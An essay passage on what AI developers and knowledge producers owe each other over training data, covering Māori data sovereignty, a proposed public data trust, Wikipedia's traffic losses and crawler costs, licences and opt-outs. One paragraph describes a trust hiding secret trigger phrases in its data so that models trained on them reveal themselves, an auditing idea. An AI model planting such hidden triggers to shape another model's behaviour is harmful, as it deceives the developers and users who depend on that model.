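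The FAIR and CARE principles can conflict. Under FAIR, a public archive that holds old recordings of Māori elders would make them easy to download, while under CARE it would first ask the elders' descendants for permission. Even if public money paid for the recordings, that did not make the songs public property, so the argument that governments should open their statistics does not settle what they should do with such a collection.

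### Whether a community can owe content to outsiders

Small or mistreated communities still have a duty to rescue. If only the villagers know that a local berry is poisonous, and visitors are eating it, the villagers ought to warn them. But a one-sentence warning fulfils that duty. It gives no developer a claim to the village's stories, ceremonies or recorded speech, which outsiders rarely need in order to avoid serious harm.

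An appeal to fair play also fails, because fair play requires people to do their share only in a cooperative scheme whose benefits they have accepted. A community has not accepted such benefits when others have taken its land, discouraged its language and then trained models on what was left.

A community's own members have a stronger claim. A Māori speaker in Sydney may want a good chatbot in her language more than she wants control over the recordings, and an elder with poor sight may need speech recognition now. Te Hiku can answer them because it built tools for speakers while withholding the recordings from companies. Guardians who refused every outside offer and built nothing would owe those members an explanation.

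An organization may not speak for everyone in its community. Te Hiku can decide about recordings that people entrusted to it, but it cannot forbid a Māori novelist to license her own books to a developer. Its authority covers only its collection and the promises it made to contributors. Its refusal also does not excuse the New Zealand government from publishing its own laws and health advice in Māori, which has been an official language since 1987. That text would help models learn the language without requiring anyone to give up a recording.

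### Supply with conditions attached

Te Hiku's licence lets it share some data without giving up control. Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023), in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, propose something similar for a whole country. A public data trust would collect text and images from the web and license them to commercial developers for a percentage of their revenue. Trustees with a legal duty to act for the public would set the terms and could require outside audits of the models. The money would go to funds that support, for example, artists whose work the models use. A trust that controlled most of the data would have a great deal of bargaining power, while a single writer who withholds her pages has almost none because developers can do without them.

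The trust would have to stop developers from using other data as well. Chan and colleagues suggest three checks. The trust could hide secret phrases in its data, each paired with a reply that only a model trained on them would give. It could ask for copies of the model saved during training, then repeat short stretches to see whether training on its data turns each copy into the next. Finally, it could compare the finished model with the one the public uses. They concede that these methods may fail. Nobody knows whether such phrases can be reliably hidden from a developer, and repeating even part of the training is expensive.

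Synthetic data would weaken the trust's position. So would open government data, because developers would not pay for data that the law makes free. Chan and colleagues also worry that a government could press the trust to remove politically inconvenient facts. They propose giving the trust independence like a central bank's, and a share of the licence fees so that it would not depend on ministers for money. The dismissal at the Bureau of Labor Statistics shows that such independence can be fragile, and a trust that supplied every large model would be a far more tempting target than one statistical office.

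A compulsory national trust would also suit Te Hiku badly, because it would hand the decision to the state. Chan and colleagues consider forcing technology platforms to transfer their users' data to such a trust, but they would allow other trusts alongside it. A trust run by Māori would fit the CARE principles much better.

People may need little persuading to contribute to a public project. In *Trust by Context, Not by Design*, Wildemann and Ambach (2026) had Swiss residents ask a chatbot about upcoming referendums, then asked whether they would donate the anonymised conversation to train an open Swiss model. Of the 205 people in the final sample, 91.7% agreed. Neither a label explaining how the system handled data nor a set of controls over the data's use measurably changed that share.

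The figure probably overestimates how many people would donate in real life. The donation was simulated, although participants learned this only afterwards, and the researchers recruited about half of them through their own contacts, university networks and LinkedIn. The analysis also leaves out 79 people who did not finish the survey. Even if all of them had refused, about 66% would still have agreed. But this was a non-commercial academic project in Switzerland, where people trust such institutions, so the result is weak evidence of how many would give the same conversations to a company.

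Of the 102 participants who received controls, 67.6% allowed academic research only, 59.8% wanted their data deleted once the research was finished, and 47.1% insisted on servers in Switzerland. The academic-only condition is hard to keep with an open model, because companies can download it too. The project would have to use conversations donated on that condition only in models it does not release, or tell donors before they agree that businesses may also benefit.

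## Wikipedia and the obligations of those who use a commons

Wikipedia's volunteers cannot reserve their work for academic research, as many of the Swiss participants wanted to do with their conversations. Everyone who edits the encyclopedia accepts a licence that lets anybody copy the text, even for profit, if they credit the source and share adaptations on the same terms. AI companies have used Wikipedia's text as training data since at least 2019, according to the white paper *Wikimedia, the commons, and the new AI knowledge loop* (Tarkowski and Valdelli, 2026). Wikimedia's Swiss association, Wikimedia CH, commissioned the paper and wrote it with the think tank Open Future.

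Wikipedia has therefore already met the obligations that knowledge producers would have under the most demanding view. It is less clear what developers owe to a shared resource they use heavily, and how far the Wikimedia Foundation, the American nonprofit that runs the site, may go to protect it.

### What copying uses up

Unlike the grass in a shared pasture, a Wikipedia article is not used up when people read it. In 1968 the biologist Garrett Hardin argued that herders who share a pasture will ruin it, since each gets the full value of an extra cow but bears only part of the damage. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied real pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems, and found that many communities had avoided this outcome for generations by making and enforcing their own rules.

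Charlotte Hess and Ostrom applied this work to information in a 2003 article and in the book *Understanding Knowledge as a Commons* (2007). They distinguish the ideas in a text from the artifacts that carry them, such as a web page, and from the facilities that store the artifacts, such as a library or servers. Nobody can use up the idea that aspirin reduces clotting, and copying a page about it takes almost no resources. But a server can handle only a limited number of requests at once, so a crawler that downloads thousands of pages may slow the site for everyone else.

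Wikipedia also depends on volunteers' time and readers' attention, both of which are limited. A volunteer who spends an evening removing invented text pasted from a chatbot cannot spend it updating the page on aspirin. A reader who gets an answer from a chatbot has little reason to open the article, where they might have corrected a mistake or seen a request for donations.

The lasting commons that Ostrom studied tended to have similar rules. People who took more also contributed more, most users had a say in the rules, someone watched for abuse, and penalties started small. These findings are about what keeps a commons going and do not prove that anyone has a duty to it, but they are a useful guide to what a developer would have to accept if it wanted Wikipedia to last.

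### The cycle that sustained Wikipedia

Volunteers write Wikipedia's articles, and readers' donations pay for most of the servers and staff, so the site needs visitors. Tarkowski and Valdelli describe a cycle in which editors write articles, Google shows them to people who search, some of those people visit, and a few become editors or give money. Google got better search results and Wikipedia got readers, though the two had never negotiated terms.

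In 2012 Google began displaying facts from Wikipedia directly on its results page. People got their answers faster, but fewer had a reason to click through to Wikipedia. In 2015 Dario Taraborelli, then head of research at the Wikimedia Foundation, called this kind of problem the paradox of reuse. The Foundation wants everyone to share in all knowledge, so a service that spreads Wikipedia's content advances its mission, but it can also take away the visits that new content depends on.

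Connor McMahon and two colleagues tested the relationship between Google and Wikipedia in 2017 by silently removing Wikipedia content from some people's Google results. Those people clicked on results significantly less often, which suggests that Google had become less useful to them. The researchers also found that Google's boxes of Wikipedia content significantly reduced visits to Wikipedia. A chatbot can go much further than these boxes by combining several articles and answering follow-up questions.

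A simple model shows how the loss could grow. Suppose the number of editors is eventually proportional to the number of visits, and a 1% fall in editors makes articles enough worse to reduce visits by a%. If chatbots multiply visits by s at first, the number of editors is eventually multiplied by

s^(1/(1 − a))

An 8% fall in visits means that s is 0.92. If readers never notice that there are fewer editors, a is 0 and Wikipedia loses 8% of its editors. If a is 0.5, it loses about 15%, and as a approaches 1, it loses nearly all of them. The right value of a is unknown. Tarkowski and Valdelli note that nobody has precisely measured how much Wikipedia gained from the search cycle, and they describe an AI-related fall in editing as more hypothetical than the fall in visits.

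### How many readers Wikipedia has lost

In October 2025 the Foundation announced that human page views were about 8% lower than in the same months of 2024. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* quotes the Foundation's warning that fewer visits may mean fewer volunteers and donors.

The 8% figure depends on telling people from bots. The Foundation noticed a surge of apparently human traffic, mostly from Brazil, and better detection showed that much of it came from bots built to look like people. It then reclassified its traffic data for March to August 2025. If similar bots were counted as people in 2024, the real fall in readers was smaller than 8%.

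The decline has continued. Tarkowski and Valdelli report that human page views across all language editions were 11.7% lower on average in the first five months of 2026. The total for May, 12.4 billion, was the lowest for any month since the current records began in 2015. They also give these figures on where the traffic comes from:

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of human traffic that comes from search engines | 48% (2022) | 36% (2025) |
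| Monthly page views by bots that identify themselves | 5.9 billion (October 2023) | 3.5 billion (March 2026) |
| Monthly page views by other automated visitors | 0.9 billion (2021) | 4.5 billion (September 2025) |

Both later bot figures cover single months, so they are weak evidence about the long-term trend. But the growth has been among bots that do not identify themselves, which are the hardest to count or hold to any rules.

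We cannot tell from these totals how much of the decline AI caused. The Foundation also blames social media, where many younger people now look for information. Christophe Henner (2026), a former chair of the Foundation's board, complains more broadly in his essay *Wikipedia at 25* that the internet is booming and Wikipedia is not.

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, isolated the effect of AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above its search results. After Google introduced them, search traffic to the English Wikipedia fell relative to the comparison group, even though the summaries often cite Wikipedia and could have helped it. Southern (2026), in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*, puts the drop at about 5% and reports that Google disputes the measure.

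The effect on people who saw a summary was probably larger, because many readers of the English edition live outside the United States, the data include other search engines, and Google showed summaries for only some searches. If a quarter of the search traffic was exposed, a 5% fall overall would mean a 20% fall within that quarter. The estimate also leaves out people who went straight to a chatbot.

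### What crawlers cost

Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025), in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*, explain why a bot's visit costs the Foundation more than a person's. People tend to read the same popular pages, so the Foundation keeps copies of those pages in data centres near them and serves them cheaply. Crawlers go through everything, including pages that nobody has opened for months, and those requests have to travel to a main data centre, which costs more.

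The team found that bots accounted for about 35% of page views but at least 65% of this expensive traffic. On those figures, the average page view by a bot produces roughly three and a half times as much expensive traffic as the average page view by a person. The bandwidth used to download images, videos and other files had also grown by 50% since January 2024, mostly because automated programs were collecting pictures for AI models.

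The load from bots leaves less capacity for emergencies. When former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, his English article had more than 2.8 million views in a day, and many people played a 90-minute video of a 1980 debate. For about an hour, some of the Foundation's internet connections were full and pages loaded slowly for some readers, until engineers rerouted traffic. Mueller and colleagues say that the site should have handled the surge easily, and would have had more spare capacity without the bots.

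The 65% covers every kind of bot, not only those run by AI companies. Copyhype's *Will Fair Use Undermine the Open Web* (2026) cites the Foundation as saying that bots associated with AI training make up nearly a third of its most bandwidth-intensive traffic. The Foundation's chief executive, Bernadette Meehan, said there is "a literal dollar cost to that behavior", but neither account gives the amount.

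Smaller projects have the same trouble and fewer engineers to deal with it. Tarkowski and Valdelli cite a 2025 survey of 43 museums, libraries and similar institutions in which 27 blamed AI training bots for recent jumps in traffic. In one week, coordinated bots scraped OpenStreetMap, a free map made by volunteers, from 100,000 internet addresses.

### Whether models are worse without Wikipedia

In November 2025 the Foundation also said that when developers leave Wikipedia out, models' answers become significantly less accurate, less diverse and less verifiable. If so, developers have a selfish reason to look after it, and everyone who uses a chatbot has an interest in Wikipedia's survival.

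The best test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one without Wikipedia. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, comes fairly close. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the Pile, a mixed collection of text, leaving out one kind of source at a time, including Wikipedia. Varied web pages and books mattered most.

This is weak support for the Foundation. Wikipedia made up only about 1.5% of the Pile, so removing it would probably do less harm than removing a much larger source, even if each of its sentences were more useful. Many other websites also copy or paraphrase Wikipedia, so a model trained without it still learns much of its content. The models were also far smaller than current ones.

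Developers' choices show that they have valued Wikipedia. When OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020, the model went through Wikipedia about 3.4 times and through less than half of a much larger collection of web pages. Tarkowski and Valdelli write that developers have also used Wikipedia as a standard for judging the quality of other text. But these choices don't show that developers have measured how much accuracy Wikipedia adds.

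The point about verifiability applies to retrieval. A chatbot that fetches an article can link to it so readers can check the article's sources, but training on the article gives them nothing to check.

The Foundation's claim is therefore plausible but largely untested for large models. Its complaint about costs does not depend on that claim, because a company that uses up the Foundation's network capacity burdens other people even if its model learns nothing.

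### Stack Overflow

Tarkowski and Valdelli treat Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions for free, as a warning. At its peak, the site received more than 200,000 questions a month, and its answers were an important source of training data for the models that later replaced it. After AI coding tools spread in late 2022, monthly questions fell by over 75%, and by early 2025 they were back to levels last seen around the site's launch in 2008.

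AI caused at least part of this. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024) compared Stack Overflow with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful at the time. They estimated that activity on Stack Overflow fell by about 25% relative to those sites within six months of ChatGPT's release.

People who asked a chatbot instead of posting a question did nothing wrong. The chatbot answered at once, and many of the missing questions had probably been asked before. But when a new version of a program has a fault that nobody has described, an exchange with a chatbot stays in one company's records, whereas a question and answer on Stack Overflow would have helped everyone who met the fault later, including developers training the next model.

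Tarkowski and Valdelli are too confident in expecting Wikipedia to follow the same path if it does not act. Each question on Stack Overflow was a contribution, so the site lost new material as soon as people stopped asking, whereas most people who read Wikipedia never edit it. An article also remains useful for years after its last editor has left. If Wikipedia's page views kept falling by 11.7% a year, they would take about 11 years to fall by 75%. Such a slow decline would give the Foundation time to respond, but it would also be easier to ignore.

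One of the white paper's suggestions is that developers share data on what people ask and which answers they rate badly or find wrong. This would help both sides. Editors would know where an article was missing or out of date, and developers would lose little, provided they removed anything that could identify their users.

### Whether an open licence is a gift without conditions

*Wait, not like that*, by the writer Molly White, describes how people feel when somebody uses their free work in a way they dislike. A volunteer finds her article in an e-book that a stranger is selling, or a photographer sees his picture of an animal in a cryptocurrency scheme. White sympathises but thinks no licence can forbid every unwelcome use and keep the benefits of openness. If a child learns how compound interest works from a Wikipedia editor's explanation, she asks, does it matter whether the child read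 it in ChatGPT?

Khattar and Kostakis (2026) side with the volunteers in *Mining the commons*. They consider mass scraping legal but unethical, because contributors cannot allow public uses of their work while refusing corporate ones, and because the commons gets nothing back from the models. The first reason is weak, since the licence has always allowed commercial use and contributors who object can publish elsewhere on stricter terms. As with open-access articles, people who permit any use cannot fairly complain about one merely because they did not foresee it.

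Wikipedia's licence requires those who reuse its text to give credit and to share adapted versions on the same terms. But Creative Commons, the nonprofit that writes these licences, notes that they apply only where copyright does, and that many uses in AI fall outside copyright in many countries. A developer may therefore have no legal duty to meet either condition.

Giving credit can be a moral obligation even when the law doesn't require it. A student who copies a chapter from a book whose copyright has expired breaks no law, but she does wrong if she presents it as her own. Using other people's work honestly includes crediting them, whatever the licence says. How much credit a developer owes depends on what is possible. As with scientific papers, it is much easier to credit a source that a model retrieves than one it was trained on.

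The licence also covers only the text. A museum that lets anyone photograph its paintings has not agreed to let a film crew fill the gallery all day. Similarly, a volunteer who gives away an article does not give anyone a right to unlimited use of the Foundation's servers, which other people's donations pay for. Limiting that use is the clearest obligation developers have, since it requires only that they not push their costs onto others.

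It is harder to show that a developer must help Wikipedia survive. Wikipedia drew readers away from Encyclopaedia Britannica, which stopped printing in 2012. It had also copied many early articles from Britannica's 1911 edition, whose copyright had expired. Few people think Wikipedia owed Britannica compensation, and losing readers to a better service is not in itself an injustice.

But developers rely on new work by Wikipedia's volunteers while drawing away visitors who might join them, whereas Wikipedia did not need Britannica to keep producing new editions. The principle of fair play also applies better to developers than to a publisher with a chatbot subscription. Wikipedia is a cooperative scheme, and companies that build it into their products have sought out its benefits knowing where they come from. They therefore owe something towards its upkeep, even if the licence does not require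 it.

### What the Foundation asks for

The Foundation summarises its position as "our content is free, our infrastructure is not". It wants credit and links from everyone who reuses the content, and payment from companies that need it in bulk. Anyone may still read or copy the articles.

The Wikimedia Foundation sells bulk access through Wikimedia Enterprise, which began in 2021 with Google as its first customer. *Wikimedia Foundation Strikes Deals with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, and Perplexity* reports that paying customers get daily copies of the data, a live stream of edits and technical support, on terms that are not public. A free plan has fewer updates. Tarkowski and Valdelli list most major AI developers as partners, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

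Enterprise earned $8.3 million in the financial year 2024–25, about 4% of the Foundation's revenue, which is too little to replace donations. Its customers are paying for a service they find useful, so the deals do not show that they accept any duty to the commons.

In October 2026 the Foundation asked a federal court in New York, which is hearing copyright claims against OpenAI and Microsoft, to let it file a brief supporting neither side (Rijo 2026, *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use*). The brief argues that training on copied text is probably fair use, a legal exception that allows some copying without permission, and that scraping a page should not even count as a "use" for copyright purposes. But when a chatbot fetches pages and reproduces them in its answers, the Foundation thinks this is probably not fair use, so the developer must follow the source's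 licence. For Wikipedia, that means giving credit and sharing on the same terms. Many other organizations also asked to file briefs, and the judge approved 56 on 6 November (Hendrix 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*).

The Foundation has interests on both sides. Wikipedia's editors find vandalism and plagiarism with machine-learning tools, which strict copyright rules might make harder to build. They also need newspapers and journals to cite. In a statement quoted in The A.V. Club's *Wikipedia chooses the middle ground in New York Times and OpenAI lawsuit*, the Foundation warns that unlimited fair use could lead to a more closed web with fewer sources available. Tarkowski and Valdelli similarly argue that robots.txt rules, paywalls and software that blocks bots can make it harder for Wikipedia's volunteers to consult sources. A publisher that closes its site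 to stop AI companies may therefore unintentionally weaken Wikipedia too.

The brief's legal distinction between training and retrieval does not quite match the moral one, because an answer from a model's parameters can replace a visit to Wikipedia just as completely as an answer from a fetched page. The distinction makes more sense for credit, which a developer can easily give when a model retrieves a page but often cannot give for training.

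### Who should pay for the upkeep

White warns developers that by draining free projects they are destroying their own food supply. This is good advice to developers as a group but weak advice to any one of them. Suppose that keeping Wikipedia healthy takes $20 million a year beyond what donors give, and that ten developers would each gain $5 million a year from it. Together they would gain $50 million, so the money would be well spent. But no single developer would pay $20 million to gain $5 million, and each would prefer the others to pay. If all ten had to pay $2 million, each would come out $3 million ahead. (The figures are invented.)

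Khattar and Kostakis propose a compulsory "commons levy" on companies that use shared resources heavily for profit. It would be part of a long-term settlement among those companies, governments, philanthropists and the institutions that maintain the commons. They doubt that goodwill will be enough, and cite OpenSSL, free software that protects much of the internet's traffic. OpenSSL was receiving about $2,000 a year in donations when researchers found a serious flaw in it in 2014, and the emergency funding that followed did not last.

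Khattar and Kostakis are warier of the Foundation's private deals, which they compare to enclosure, when landowners fenced off fields that villagers had shared. The comparison is strained, because villagers lost the use of the fields, whereas anyone can still read and copy Wikipedia after Microsoft has paid for faster delivery. Khattar and Kostakis accept that charging heavy users is not enclosure, but they object to deals that are secret, involve only a few companies and give volunteers no real oversight. They are right that the terms are not public.

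They worry that the Foundation could come to depend on its customers and start catering to them. They would cap the share of its budget that any one company or industry may supply, and reserve some of the money for neglected language editions. That danger is distant, since Enterprise brings in 4% of revenue, but a cap would be easier to adopt now than after the Foundation had hired staff with the money.

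Tarkowski and Valdelli want Wikimedia to be more assertive. They propose that by 2030, anyone who uses the commons for AI on a large scale should have to support it by giving credit, being open about how they use it, and contributing money or other help. They reject both closing the commons, which would make it less useful, and leaving it open in the hope that users will give something back. They also want Wikimedia to work with public AI projects, such as the Swiss model Apertus, to build chatbots and other tools that send readers back to Wikipedia.

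Unlike payment alone, this plan directly addresses the loss of readers. But it would be expensive, and people who prefer ChatGPT may keep using it. The conditions on access are a bigger problem, because Wikipedia's existing text is published under a licence that lets anyone reuse it if they follow its terms. The Foundation can attach new conditions to its services, but not to copies that people already have.

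Creative Commons hopes to influence developers by changing norms. Its planned CC Signals would let people state how AI systems may use their work and what they expect in return. The options in a 2025 draft included credit and contributions to the wider commons. The signals would give volunteers a choice between unrestricted use and closure, and developers could no longer claim not to know what volunteers wanted. But White doubts that companies which have ignored authors' wishes so far will start to respect them just because they are asked to. She wants creators to bargain collectively, as unions do, and win enforceable terms on payment, credit and investment in the commons.

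That kind of bargaining needs a credible threat, and volunteers cannot threaten to withhold text they have irrevocably given away. The Foundation can, however, withhold convenient, fast and up-to-date delivery of that text.

### Whether a free encyclopedia may slow down a crawler

The New York Times' *Wikipedia Is Battling for the Soul of the Internet* (2026) reports that the Wikimedia Foundation has begun restricting certain scrapers' access. The Foundation's slides, *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*, say that some bots ignore both robots.txt and download rate limits.

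Slowing down a crawler is consistent with the Foundation's mission to spread free knowledge, because a crawler that slows the site for a million readers keeps the Foundation from reaching them. The crawler's developer can still get the text, since the Foundation publishes complete copies of Wikipedia's articles, called dumps, that anybody can download for free. A developer that instead sends millions of separate requests for the same articles has chosen the method that costs the Foundation most. Making it wait is the kind of mild penalty that Ostrom found in commons that lasted.

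Images are a harder case. HaeB, a Wikipedia editor who replied to Mueller and colleagues, pointed out that for more than ten years there had been no public dump of the files on Wikimedia Commons, the movement's collection of free media. There was no approved way to get them all in bulk. Birgit Mueller answered that companies also scrape material that is available in dumps or through Enterprise, because they prefer one tool that works on every website. Both points are fair. The missing dump may excuse a developer for scraping photographs, but not for scraping articles or the Foundation's bug tracker.

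HaeB's deeper concern was the right to fork, which means to copy a whole project and continue it elsewhere. The Foundation promises in its principles to support this right whatever the copier's motive. The right protects volunteers against the Foundation itself, since they could take a copy of everything and leave if the Foundation filled the site with advertisements or fell under a government's control. HaeB thinks this is very likely a major reason Wikipedia has no advertisements.

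In April 2025 the Foundation asked bots to download media files at no more than 25 megabits a second, or about 270 gigabytes a day. If the average file is four megabytes, copying all 144 million files would take almost six years. A limit that is reasonable for protecting the servers could make it practically impossible to fork the collection, unless the Foundation offers another way to copy it. Staff said at the time that they were considering new dumps or access at a limited rate, and that they did not intend to block all downloading.

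Limits also affect people who have done nothing wrong. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, defends scraping that does no damage as a basic technique of archivists and researchers. It warns that puzzles to prove visitors are human, and software that identifies their devices, can harm privacy and make sites harder to use. White adds that such barriers can shut out disabled people, who are among those the work was meant for. Notes from a Wikimedia Foundation workshop, in *Responsible Use of Infrastructure*, discuss giving known bots trusted status and sparing ordinary users as far as possible.

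The Foundation may fairly limit bots according to how much load they create, and charge those who need more. It has a weaker case for setting limits according to whether it approves of a bot's purpose, although in its slides it talks about giving preference to traffic from people and from projects that serve its mission. When capacity is short, readers should come first, and a volunteer's repair tool should take priority over a company's repeated downloads of the same page. But when there is capacity to spare, the Foundation has no good reason to refuse a well-behaved crawler just because a company owns it, since Wikipedia promises free knowledge to everyone.

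## The case that developers bear the responsibility

The Wikimedia Foundation can do only a few things about what models learn, such as slowing down a crawler. The developer decides almost everything else, including which pages to keep and what the finished chatbot does when it has no good source, and usually sells the result. Many people conclude that developers are responsible for bad answers caused by bad training data.

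A carmaker that fits bad brakes can't excuse itself by saying that the best supplier refused to deal with it. It has to find another supplier, make the brakes itself or not sell the car. AI developers are in a similar position. Unlike a car, though, a chatbot can be useless on one subject and still be useful on others, so its developer can also warn users about the gap.

### What developers control

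In a September 2026 court filing, part of its defence against a group of authors, OpenAI (2026) described how it builds its models. It collects between hundreds of billions and tens of trillions of words and removes duplicates, including near-copies and passages that many book reviews quote. During training it measures how well the model predicts unseen text. It then trains the model further to hold a conversation and refuse unsafe requests, and has people try to get around its safeguards.

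OpenAI also tries to stop its models from repeating copyrighted text. It trains them to refuse requests for it, and a filter compares each output with training passages that the models are prone to repeat. OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for text from the authors' books and found 14 cases of copying, 12 of them 32 words or shorter. The authors' side searched a larger sample and found a lower rate.

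A developer that badly wants to prevent a particular kind of output can therefore make it very rare. False doses are harder to catch than copied sentences, because software can find copies by matching words, without checking whether they are true. But anyone can download a list of retracted papers, and removing those papers from a collection takes much the same kind of matching as removing duplicates.

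Developers also choose their sources. OpenAI trained GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 partly on books from Library Genesis, a pirate library, but did not use those books to train the later models at issue in the lawsuit. A developer can pay for better text, give some sources more weight than others, and test the model on subjects where mistakes are dangerous.

Even a publisher that opens its site depends on developers' training choices. In OpenAI's account, a model learns that John Adams was the second American president because thousands of texts mention it. OpenAI also avoids repeating an excerpt until the model has been through the whole training set, so that the model doesn't memorise the wording. This is sensible for copyright, but the model may see the only guide to a rare disease too rarely to learn from it. The developer would have to give the guide more weight or let the chatbot retrieve it.

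### Five ways to assign responsibility

In *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007), the political philosopher David Miller asks how to decide who must fix a bad situation when several people could. He discusses this mainly for problems such as poverty. Leaving aside a finer distinction about causes, his criteria are who caused the problem, who is to blame for it, who benefits, who is able to fix it, and who has a special connection to the people suffering from it.

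The table applies these questions to a patient who gets a wrong answer from a commercial chatbot. One publisher has closed an aspirin page that dozens of open sites could replace, and a clinic has closed the only current guide to a rare disease. The scores run from 0 (no reason to hold the party responsible) to 3 (a strong reason). They are rough judgments, and Miller did not assign them.

| Question | Developer | Aspirin publisher | Clinic |
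|---|---|---|---|
| Who caused the wrong answer? | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Who is to blame? | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Who benefits from the chatbot? | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Who is able to prevent the error? | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Who is connected to the patient? | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The developer built the system that gave the answer, so it did the most to cause the outcome. How much blame it deserves depends on what it could have foreseen. It deserves a lot if it never tested the chatbot on rare diseases, and much less if it tested carefully and added warnings. The clinic deserves some blame if it knew that patients were getting outdated advice and could easily have helped.

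Miller uses "connection" to mean ties such as family or nationality. A chatbot's user has a weaker tie to the developer, but he is at least a customer, and the developer invited him to rely on the chatbot. The clinic has a strong tie to him even if he has never been there, because it exists to treat people with his disease.

The clinic scores higher than the developer only on ability, because the developer can warn the patient but cannot supply the new treatment. Adding up the scores would be a mistake, because Miller offers no formula for combining them, and in an emergency a high score on ability alone can determine who must act. It need not determine who pays, since a rescuer may ask for payment afterwards.

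Holding the developer responsible also doesn't excuse the clinic, just as other people's inaction doesn't excuse Singer's bystander at the pond. Strong grounds for holding developers responsible are not enough to show that they owe everything and producers owe nothing.

### Taking without asking

A common argument for that claim starts from ownership.

1. A text belongs to the people who wrote or published it.
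2. Nobody has a right to take what belongs to others without their consent.
3. Developers took texts for training without consent.
4. Nobody can owe what another has no right to take.
5. Therefore, producers do not owe developers access.

The fourth premise is false. A man who borrows $100 from a friend owes her the money, but she may not take it out of his wallet. Similarly, a clinic could owe patients access to its guide even if no developer may copy the guide without asking.

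The first premise is also too broad. The medical publisher wrote its page about aspirin, but it doesn't own the fact that aspirin reduces clotting. A developer that learns that fact from a newspaper has taken nothing from the publisher.

The argument does show that developers can't use a duty to supply text to excuse having already taken it. It also gives producers a grievance, and a company that copied a publisher's archive without asking is badly placed to complain when the publisher closes its site. But a patient with a rare disease didn't copy anything, and the developer's conduct is a poor reason to leave him with outdated treatment.

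### Two arguments for a right to restrict training

People learn from other people's work all the time, and few authors think that readers need permission. Anyone who claims a right to forbid AI training has to explain why that right wouldn't also cover forbidding a student to learn from a library book. The philosopher James H. McIntyre offers two answers in *The Right to Restrict AI Training* (2026). Bozenhard summarises and criticises his argument in *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training* (2026).

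For the first argument, McIntyre assumes that creators have rights as strong as patents, which would let them block many more uses than copyright does. When a person learns from a work, their right to freedom of thought usually outweighs the creator's right. AI models have no moral status, so they have no freedom of thought to protect, and the creator's right stands. But McIntyre doubts that creators have such strong rights.

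His second argument, which he prefers, compares a website to an art gallery. A gallery may let people look at the paintings but forbid photography. Similarly, a website's owner may let people read it in a browser but forbid crawlers that copy it for AI training. This requires only the ordinary right to decide which equipment visitors may use, not a new right over ideas.

Bozenhard objects that the second argument protects the gallery owner, not the painter. McIntyre replies that creators can negotiate with site owners, but Bozenhard thinks only a few famous artists have the power to. Meta trains AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts going back to 2007, and in many countries users have no practical way to refuse. An illustrator who needs Instagram to find customers has to accept this or lose her audience.

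This objection is serious for scientists, whose publishers own the websites, but not for the medical publisher, which runs its own, so the gallery argument fits that publisher well. The argument is weaker for copies already made, because a gallery that bans cameras today has no obvious claim on photographs visitors took before the ban. It also leaves open whether the owner should use its right to forbid copying. A gallery may forbid photography, but if a visitor collapses and a doctor on the phone needs a picture of the visitor's rash, the guards should let someone take it.

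Bozenhard proposes another way to distinguish people from models, which he calls inspirational responsibility. People who draw on others' work have to answer for how they do it. We blame plagiarists and praise James Joyce for what he made of Homer's *Odyssey*. A model can't take part in this practice because it can't give reasons or deserve blame. Bozenhard thinks the practice is worth protecting because it sustains originality, trust among creators and honesty about sources. He admits he has not yet worked out what property right would follow.

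A photocopier can't answer for what it copies either, and we hold the person who used it responsible. Bozenhard considers this reply and worries that if developers are also held responsible, responsibility may spread over too many people. But a company has managers, contracts and a legal department, which make it relatively easy to hold to account. His argument is a better reason to make developers answer for crediting their sources than to restrict training.

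### Objections to opting out

Developers often say that producers who dislike training can opt out. Critics object that this puts the burden on the wrong party. A company can use the text until told to stop, while millions of site owners have to learn about robots.txt and keep up with new crawlers.

In their case against OpenAI, news publishers reject the idea that they silently gave permission to use their work, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026), a summary on an advocacy site for authors. They say that copyright is not an "opt out" regime and that they objected anyway, in their terms of use, by blocking bots and by suing. OpenAI replies that they could have opted out earlier. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*, this argument depends on when OpenAI disclosed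 its page-fetching agent, ChatGPT-User, which it did in March 2023.

That reply has no force for the early models. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 but did not announce its training crawler, GPTBot, until August 2023, so a publisher that wanted to keep its pages out of GPT-3 had no such crawler to name in its robots.txt file. The reply has some force for retrieval since then.

An opt-out also usually applies to a website, not to a work. An author can't edit the robots.txt file of a site that has pirated her novel. *Don't train your model on my novel* describes authors who instead print a refusal on the copyright page, as a sizeable minority of recent books do. These statements probably lack legal force, but they make it hard for a developer to claim that the author didn't object.

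Asking everyone first would also have problems. Spending five minutes contacting the owner of each of Dolma's 45 million web domains would take one person working full time about 1,900 years. Most owners would never answer, some are dead, and training only on sites whose owners replied would probably overrepresent companies with marketing departments.

An opt-out is a reasonable compromise when people know about it, can use it easily and can change their minds later. Hospitals use opt-outs on roughly these grounds for some research on patient records. AI training fails the last condition, because withdrawing a page does not remove its effects from a finished model. Developers therefore have reason to be more careful about consent before training than before retrieval, which a site can stop at any time.

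Some scholars would leave training legal but make developers pay for it through a levy or a compulsory licence. *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* proposes giving copyright holders a new right over the use of their work in AI training. It argues that AI systems can take in vast amounts of text and paraphrase it without breaking copyright law, so news publishers may lose the readers who pay for the reporting.

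### The cases against OpenAI

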